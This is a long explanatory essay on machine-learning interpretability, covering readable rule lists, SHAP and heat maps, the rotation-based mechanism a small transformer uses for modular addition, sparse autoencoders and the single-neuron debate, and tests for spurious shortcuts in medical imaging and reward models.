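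A *rule list* is shorter still. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the best-known example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Some US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool that can draw on more than 100 facts, to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Rudin's rule list predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

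Rudin objects to explaining a black box afterwards because the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original model. If it matches in 90% of cases, a reader can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10%. This is a strong objection to the simpler stand-in on Selbst and Barocas's list.

The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests, which combine many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Rudin considers this trade-off largely a myth for tables of data whose columns already mean something. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. People who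 can read a model also find mistakes in the data, and correcting those can improve the next version.

Results on the pneumonia records support both sides. In the 1990s logistic regression was much less accurate than the neural networks, but the additive model later did better than every method compared with it. Much of the earlier gap in accuracy was evidently due to logistic regression fitting straight lines, which can't follow a risk that jumps at certain ages.

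The case that readable models are less accurate is much stronger for images and language, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing. Nobody has a short rule list that recognises dogs. Mouton and colleagues' robust networks, whose features people recognise more easily, were less accurate on familiar medical images. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and these were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks at identifying bird species. However, they compare features that the network learned, so a person may not see what makes two patches alike. It seems fair to expect developers to try a readable model for a credit score or a hospital table before claiming that they need a black box, but developers of chatbots don't have that option.

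### Changing the input

The simplest test of an existing model is to remove or alter part of an input and compare the outputs. This requires no access to the weights, and a changed output shows directly that the model responds to the alteration. An unchanged output is much weaker evidence, because the model may still use the part that was altered. Suppose a model refuses a loan to anyone who has a late payment or an overdraft, and an applicant has both. The model still refuses if only one is removed, so the test reveals the rule only when both are removed. With 20 inputs, there are 1,048,576 possible choices of which to keep and which to remove.

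The analyst also has to replace whatever is removed with something else. Covering a dog's head with a grey square hides the head but adds a shape that may never have appeared in the training data, and the network's output could change for that reason alone.

Retraining without the input avoids the second problem, but it tests whether the data contain a substitute for that input and reveals little about what the original model used. Substitutes are common. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues blanked out 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random and retrained a network on what was left. The network still classified more than 60% of the photographs correctly.

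### Scores and heat maps

*Attribution methods* give each part of an input a number for how much it influenced one prediction. For an image, software usually displays these numbers as a heat map. The quickest method uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if that part of the input changed very slightly. This method can miss an input that has already had its full effect. If a model raises an applicant's risk score for each missed payment up to three and then stops, the gradient for missed payments is zero for someone with six, even though those payments may be why the applicant was refused.

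LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a small linear model to the results. SHAP uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a team. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when it has only the inputs in the set $S$. With $n$ inputs, the credit for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

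which is the average difference that input $i$ makes over every order in which the inputs could arrive. In the loan example, start from an applicant with a clean record. Whichever mark arrives first causes the refusal and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of 0.5. That is a better answer than the two zeros from removing them one at a time.

Two competent analysts could publish different SHAP scores for the same decision, because the scores depend on how each analyst fills in the missing inputs. Suppose half of all applicants have both a late payment and an overdraft, half have neither, and the model uses only late payments. For an applicant with both, the model outputs 1, and SHAP divides the difference between that and the average output of 0.5 between the two inputs. If the analyst fills in a missing value from applicants who match on the known one, the late payment can be inferred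 from the overdraft, so each gets a credit of 0.25. If the analyst fills it in at random, the late payment gets 0.5 and the overdraft gets 0. The random method correctly describes what this model computes, but it requires running the model on applicants who have a late payment or an overdraft but not both, and there are none in the data.

Some heat maps have failed more basic tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, to destroy what it had learned. Maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed, so they must have mostly reflected the outlines in the picture. Plain gradient maps did change, as they should. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy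 fell. Several common methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

Even an accurate map shows only where the evidence is. Bright pixels on a dog's head could mean that the network uses the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or a faint pattern that no person can see. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph in which the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look much the same.

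### A network that adds by rotation

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of a network's internal units. Its most complete successes are with tiny networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network adds two whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

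The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind chatbots, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*. Memorization alone could not produce it, because the network had not been trained on those pairs.

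The network's method is to place each number on a circle and add by turning. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 sits at 150° and 9 at 270°. The cosine and sine of these angles are −0.866 and 0.5 for the number 5, and 0 and −1 for the number 9. The school formulas for adding angles then give

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B = (-0.866)(0) - (0.5)(-1) = 0.5,$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B = (0.5)(0) + (-0.866)(-1) = 0.866.$$

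These are the cosine and sine of 60°, where the number 2 sits. The network doesn't look up the angle. It scores every possible answer $c$, at angle $C$, with one more identity:

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C.$$

For $c = 2$ the score is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.866 \times 0.866 = 1$, the highest possible. For $c = 3$ it is 0.866, and for $c = 8$ it is −1. The procedure never subtracts 12, because a full turn around the circle ends where it began. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a "circle-wrapping trick".

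With one circle, the wrong answer 3 scores almost as high as the right one, and with 113 numbers the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles, and a step of one covers a different angle on each. If the clock has a second circle where each hour covers 150°, the answer 3 scores −0.866 on it, which cancels its score on the first. The right answer now totals 2 and the best wrong answer totals 1. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five circles, on which each step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 parts in 113 of a full turn. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score about −2.

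No person would choose to add this way, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the method. Even with all the weights available, no one could understand the network until someone guessed that sines and cosines were the right terms for describing it.

### Checking the account

Nanda and colleagues found three pieces of evidence for this explanation. First, almost everything in the network repeats at regular intervals as the input numbers increase. Second, they used the sines and cosines of the five frequencies to rebuild the weights that turn the last layer's activity into scores, with an error of less than 0.55%. Third, the formulas for $\cos(A+B)$ and $\sin(A+B)$ explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the activity that those weights take as input.

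They also tested this explanation by altering the network's computation. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's scores with the ones that the formula predicts, the error on unseen pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. If the formula merely resembled the network's method, this replacement would probably have increased the error.

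Knowing the rotation method let the researchers track how it developed during training. The network learned it gradually, starting well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, so test scores alone would not have shown this progress. The jump came after a penalty on large weights had removed what the network had memorised.

Other networks trained on the same task looked different at first. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a variant known as the "pizza", which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 5 and 9, at 150° and 270°, the average lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60° again. Depending on the training settings, a network can learn either method or both. McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one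 general scheme, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates and only the right answer is in every group.

They also prove how few frequencies such a scheme needs. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer modulo 113 outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. With a million numbers instead of 113, 12 frequencies are enough. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the particular frequencies a network uses to the random weights it starts training with, so they are partly a matter of luck. An analyst could therefore foresee that a new network will use circles, and roughly how many, but not which ones.

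Attempts to extend the account have had mixed success. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed a general version that covers other operations, including combining permutations (ways of reordering a list). According to McCracken and colleagues, a later team analysed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found that they used a different method.

How networks multiply modulo a prime was also unclear for some time. Researchers looked for a few frequencies, but the network seemed to use all of them, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with $3^2 = 2$, $3^3 = 6$ and $3^5 = 5$. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5, and $3^5 = 5$ is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. With the numbers ordered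 by exponent, a few frequencies are enough to describe the network, which multiplies by adding exponents on a circle.

### Feature dictionaries

Large language models have no single task like addition, so researchers have tried to identify their parts one at a time. The obvious part to start with is the *neuron*, a unit whose output, or *activation*, is a single number. An analyst can collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. But these inputs don't always share a meaning. In a well-known example from 2020, a neuron in Google's image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated meanings *polysemantic*.

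The leading explanation was superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that together represent five concepts, though neither means anything alone. For example, an activation of 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second means "dog", while 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second means "apple".

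If that is right, an analyst has to recover each feature's direction. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions $d_i$ and describes each list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few of them, with strengths $s_i \ge 0$. Training minimises

$$\Big\|h - \sum_i s_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i s_i,$$

where the first part penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. In 2023 researchers at the AI company Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The following year they found millions in the much larger Claude Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), they could change the model's responses by strengthening or suppressing a feature.

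Features can also reveal a procedure that researchers did not expect. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it". Features for rhyming words, including "rabbit", were active before Claude began the next line. The researchers had assumed that it would find a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

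The dictionaries have serious limits. Anthropic's researchers had no estimate of how many features Claude Sonnet contains, and thought that finding them all might take more computing power than training the model had. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model. A feature labelled "God" might turn out to respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to religion. A dictionary also only approximates the model, so Rudin's objection applies to it.

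### The dispute over single neurons

Several researchers have recently gone back to studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that tracing a language model's computations takes no more neurons than dictionary features, which removes one reason for building the dictionary. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, but now thinks that researchers misread it.

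On the new reading, the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both cat faces and the fronts of cars seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things got that way by branching out from one pattern to related ones. One language neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and finally also "do it yourself". That phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the two seem unrelated to someone who hasn't seen the "diy" step.

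The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a version with the same size and training data and later improvements to the design. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular types, but they did not pack unrelated things together. Gorton and Lewis did get toy networks to crowd features together, but they had deliberately given the networks little room. Their results show that superposition can happen, while Cammarata's claim is about how much of it happens in practice.

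The evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one treats as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

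These choices make comparisons with the past difficult. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is about four points either way. But the standard changed along with the tools, and thezvi rightly objects in *I Can See Everything* that the figures behind such jumps are not comparable.

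In Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use tests that depend less on taste. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model as it processed each text, and its average error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the description "sport" would be enough to pass it for a neuron that fires on tennis serves. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. In the range where neurons fire strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

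A neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the hidden state that later layers read. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines what neurons add as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap translated these contributions into words with a tool called the J-lens. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that the simplest tool of this type sends a hidden state from the middle of a model straight to its final step, to show which word would come out if the remaining layers did nothing.

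One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about a password-cracking program and prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes "John" in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper, though judged by its inputs it looks polysemantic, meaning that it represents unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that a contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

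This is compatible with some earlier findings. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats many neurons as having several distinct meanings, but it classifies them by the texts that activate them, and by that standard the "John" neuron has at least two. Predicting when that neuron will fire requires knowing about both the software and the Gospel, though "John" is enough to predict its effect on the output.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network and now works at Google DeepMind, is not convinced that the larger picture has changed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports Nanda's view that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports the more serious objection, that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding, because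 neurons may do something quite different in combination. For example, an analyst could perfectly describe one neuron in the addition network as a wave that repeats at a certain frequency and have no idea that the network adds.

Rare behaviour is another difficulty. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. An activation that matters once in a million prompts would barely affect an average error measured on ordinary text, so the 2.9% figure gives little reassurance about such cases.

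Neurons have nonetheless proved useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. The long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to decompose models fully into parts that people can understand. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now puts more of its effort into practical uses such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

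## Deciding whether a strange pattern is real or spurious

After finding the pattern a model uses, an analyst still has to decide whether it will hold where the model will be used. In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting such cues in medical images, mentions models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the collapse, so such a model would do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

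### Why intuition is a poor judge

A well-known test of the attribution method LIME showed that a model was telling wolves from huskies mainly by the snow in the background. Most people accept this at once because they can picture wolves in snow. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing about the case they disagreed over which animal was in the snow and had to look it up, so the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

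People can also reject a true pattern because they can't explain it. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved suggested that these people are informed consumers who make active choices. That may be right, but the fact that such an explanation is easy to invent is not evidence for it, and the correlation would have been just as strong if nobody had thought of one.

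People therefore tend to settle strange cases by a default rule. Engineers who inspect a model usually remove what is obviously wrong and keep the rest. When a model disadvantages a protected group, some legal scholars would instead reject any pattern that nobody can explain. Selbst and Barocas object that both rules settle the case without examining the strange pattern itself. Several tests can be used to examine it, though each can mislead.

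### Data from another source

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a disease from X-rays, and a mark on the film matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases. At a second hospital the mark matches in only 50%, which makes it useless there. The table compares three imaginary models. The first uses only the mark. The second ignores the mark and uses signs of the disease, with 90% accuracy everywhere. The third uses both, and is right in 99% of cases where the mark agrees with the diagnosis and 45% of cases where it disagrees.

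| Model | First hospital | Second hospital | Cases where mark and diagnosis disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the mark | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Reads only the disease | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses both | 96.3% | 72% | 45% |

The model that relies only on signs of the disease has the lowest test score at the first hospital, so a developer who chose by that score would reject the only model that works equally well at both hospitals.

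Testing at the second hospital exposes the problem even if nobody suspects the mark. However, accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as patients with milder disease or doctors who apply the diagnosis differently. A steady score isn't conclusive either, because some spurious cues also work at other hospitals. The *RoentMod* paper, which presents a tool for making synthetic changes to chest X-rays, notes that models can estimate a patient's age from an X-ray and that enlarged hearts are more common in older people. A model that relies partly on age could do well at any hospital with a similar mix of patients and still miss the disease in younger ones.

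The models proposed in 2020 for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays are a standard example of shortcuts. Su-In Lee's team examined several of them and found that they relied on features specific to each data set, such as text markers on the film and patient positioning, rather than on clinically significant signs (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). Another hospital will have its own markers and ways of positioning patients, so there is no reason to expect these cues to work there.

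An analyst can also look for such cues in the data before training any diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used "detectives", models that each detect one property of an image, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate COVID-19 cases from the others, the property it detects could serve as a shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts that no detective was built to find.

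### A pattern that survives the move

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race using three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images. The AUROC for identifying Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99 on new images from the same collection, and between 0.96 and 0.98 when a network trained on one collection was tested on another. A network that relied on a cue tied to one hospital's equipment would be very unlikely to do so well on a different collection.

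The researchers then tested possible explanations one at a time. Without the image, body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. When the researchers removed the brightest parts of the images to hide differences in bone density, the image model's AUROC was still about 0.95.

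The researchers also couldn't find where in the images the information was. In most cases, networks did nearly as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. Covering the regions that heat maps marked as important lowered the AUROC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. Networks even did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

These checks rule out the obvious explanations better than they rule out a combination of many weak ones. Gichoya and colleagues accept that several features together could be partly responsible. One of their results also fits poorly with the rest. A model trained on a set in which diseases were equally distributed reached an AUROC of only 0.75. They report this figure without discussing it, so it is hard to know whether disease mattered more than the other tests suggest or the restricted training set was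 less informative.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for heart ultrasound. Models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients. Since ultrasound and X-rays record different things, both studies may be right.

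The X-ray pattern is therefore real in the sense that matters for prediction, although nobody can say what it consists of. Whether a diagnostic model should be allowed to use it is a separate question. Gichoya and colleagues worry that a model could use race without anyone noticing and give some groups worse diagnoses. They did not measure this harm, but they cite earlier work that found unequal performance on some of the same tasks. They recommend checking a model's results separately by race, sex and age, because removing information about race from the images seems nearly impossible.

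### Cases where the cue and the label disagree

Once an analyst suspects a particular cue, the most informative cases are those where the cue points to the wrong answer. With two possible labels, a model that follows only the cue gets all of these cases wrong, as in the last column of the table. The model that uses both the cue and the disease gets 45% of them right, so the test also detects partial reliance on the cue, which high average accuracy can hide.

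Cases where the mark and the diagnosis disagree are scarce in the data where the cue works best. Among 1,000 patients at the first hospital, there are only 50, and an accuracy of 45% measured on 50 patients has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Mislabelled patients also end up in this group, because a wrong diagnosis on a typical record makes the mark and the diagnosis disagree. If 1% of the diagnoses are wrong, about one in six of the disagreeing cases is there because of a wrong diagnosis, so it is worth having a doctor recheck those records before blaming the model.

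If the cue matches the label perfectly, the data contain no cases where the two disagree. SHORTKIT-ML mentions a data set in which scanner identity predicted hip fractures with perfect accuracy. An analyst with such data would have to find or create some new cases where they disagree.

### Editing the cue and nothing else

A model may do badly on the disagreeing cases for reasons other than the cue, since those cases can be unusual in more than one way. Changing the cue in a single input removes this doubt, provided the edit changes nothing else.

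*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combined both tests in an automated search for shortcuts in text classifiers. In the main task, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A model trained on that data may or may not have learned to use the word.

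The search starts with a language model that reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps those that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. It then looks at texts that contain the cue but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier still gives the cue's label unusually often. For the cues that remain, a second language model rewrites the text to remove the cue while keeping the meaning. If $x$ is the original text, $x'$ the edited one and $k$ the label associated with the cue, the effect on the classifier is the average of

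$$p(k \mid x') - p(k \mid x).$$

A clearly negative average means that removing the cue makes the classifier less inclined to choose that label.

BERT and RoBERTa, two older and fairly small language models, used different cues even though they were trained on the same data, so nobody could have learned of the difference from the data alone. The edits confirmed nine of ten candidate cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, which was unaffected by the cues for contradiction that BERT used. In a separate test on classifying the sentiment of reviews, the program found correlations but no cue that the classifier relied on, and retraining to remove those correlations didn't help. This negative result is reassuring because it shows that the test doesn't always find a shortcut.

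The method has a weakness when a text contains several suspected cues. The program normally removes them together and attributes the effect to each cue whose removal it can verify, so a harmless cue could be blamed for the effect of another. For a second task, detecting toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a stricter version that removes one cue and preserves the others, which seems better whenever it is practical.

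### Surface cues in reward models

Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, also learn shortcuts. Developers train them on people's choices between pairs of answers, and those choices correlate with style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five stylistic cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate the cue, then rewrote those versions to remove it. The study compared the two rewritten versions so that a reward model's preference for the rewriter's style would not be mistaken for a preference for the cue. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

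The models' preferences disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over all five cues, but the rate varied widely by cue. The models strongly preferred lists, and because people liked lists too, the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. A preference is therefore not spurious just because it relies on a surface cue. Without the human judgements, the preference for lists might have looked like the worst fault.

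The jargon result shows that a pattern can look sensible and still be wrong. Experts use technical terms, and in a sample of the training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had it. The reward models seem to have turned this slight preference into a much stronger one. Across the edited pairs, the five cues' average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Further training on examples that marked the exaggerated answer as worse reduced the average disagreement only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

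*DynaCF* (2026) makes the edit in the other direction. It takes the answer that people preferred, neutralises its formatting, wordiness or tone, and records how much its lead over the rejected answer changes and whether the reward model now prefers the rejected answer. If the method can't produce a valid edit, it sets the sensitivity score to zero. This is convenient for training, but a zero can then mean either that the preference was stable or that it wasn't tested, so anyone using the scores as an audit should separate the two cases.

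### Targets that the input should not predict

The remaining test is to use the same method to predict a *control target*, which is a label that the input should contain no information about. If a network can predict it anyway, the data contain clues to the label that are unrelated to the subject.

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict whether patients drank beer and whether they ate refried beans, using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a US study of osteoarthritis. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUROC as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. AUROC differs from accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5.

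Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as saying that the models had not found any "hidden truth about beans or beer" in the knee. The researchers also ruled out chance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that networks can fit chance associations even in random numbers. But those associations would not predict anything about new patients.

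A network can reach a score like this just by identifying which clinic an X-ray came from. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 63% of patients at one eat refried beans but only 37% at the other. A network that predicts from the clinic alone will have an AUROC of exactly 0.63. Clinics may well differ this much in their patients' diets, and they may also use different machines or put different markers on the film, which could let a network tell them apart.

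Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays your knees show if you drink beer* lists equipment and site markers among the likely cues. Attempts to remove them mostly failed because the networks used other patterns instead. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Gichoya and colleagues had the same difficulty with race.

A control target has to be chosen with care, because the images may contain real information about it. A knee X-ray may reveal something about a person's sex, age and weight, all of which could be related to beer drinking, so part of the 0.73 might come from anatomy. An analyst could estimate that part by predicting beer drinking from sex, age and weight alone. Success on a control target does not prove that a diagnosis made from the same images is spurious, but it makes a modest score for the diagnosis much less impressive. If a network predicts some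 new condition from knee X-rays with an AUROC of 0.70, and predicts beer drinking equally well, the developer needs more evidence before claiming a discovery.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Looking at disagreeing cases or editing a cue requires knowing which cue to test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heat maps and similar tools can suggest one, using models they had built with known faults. They worked with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of a single class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as sound if no cue did so for more than 10%.

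When the researchers knew about the tag and included it in the test image, heat maps highlighted it for both the faulty models and the sound models that ignored it, so an analyst could conclude very little from a highlighted tag. On the dog photographs, the researchers scored how closely each map matched an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. Four heat-map methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on the faulty models and between 0.73 and 0.81 on the sound ones.

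When the test images had no tag, the maps didn't help detect a faulty model. Maps from faulty and sound models differed somewhat, but an analyst normally has only one model and so can't compare them. The blurred background was harder still to detect with these methods, and the researchers had difficulty even when they knew it was there.

The paper also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. TCAV could confirm a visible cue if the analyst tested for it, and the lists were informative if the analyst chose a test image containing the cue, so both methods required the analyst to suspect the cue already.

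Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people would do better than these measurements suggest. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
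|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. Heat maps and concept scores lowered its rating from 4 to 3, which suggests they made people less confident, but a 3 would not stop anyone from using it. Only participants who had both a warning and the concept scores rated it below the middle of the scale. Participants who saw influential training images gave every model the same median rating.

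Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some may be able to detect unknown cues. This claim is about whether the explanations contain the information, and a person would still have to notice it. *Mask of Truth* hid parts of medical images instead. On chest X-rays, this gave strong evidence that networks were using irrelevant regions. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the accuracy figures gave no sign of a shortcut. A heat map marking the correct part of the eye would not have settled the matter either, because it would not show which feature the network used there.

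Ravuru and Srivastava's program is more practical because it proposes many possible spurious cues and uses tests to discard the bad ones. It can only propose cues that a language model can generate and express as a rule about the text, which would exclude most of the faint patterns in images, including non-robust features. For images, the best source of possible cues is probably knowledge of how the data were collected: which machines and clinics they came from, who was treated before the scan, and what staff wrote on the film.

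### Judging how developers built the model

Some patterns pass every available test and still make no sense to anyone. For these, Selbst and Barocas propose examining the development process. They want developers to record what they were trying to predict and why, where the data came from, which features and alternatives they considered, what constraints they faced, and how people would use the output. A reviewer can then judge whether those choices were reasonable, even if the pattern remains strange.

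Selbst and Barocas illustrate this with an imaginary lender whose credit model uses social media data and turns down Black applicants more often. When the engineer is asked in court what social media has to do with repaying a loan, he or she can only point to the correlation in the data. If the judge accepts only an intuitive link, the lender loses. But the records might show that the team tested the model with and without the social media data and found that including them reduced the racial gap. In that case, banning the data would have made the gap worse. The records might instead show that more intuitive features would have worked as well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas find that defence harder to assess, though they think a court should at least hear it.

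These records also help with the technical tests. They can show whether anyone tried the model on data from another source, and whether all the positive cases came from one clinic. As particular faults become well known, competent practitioners routinely check for them, and a written record makes a missing check easy to spot.

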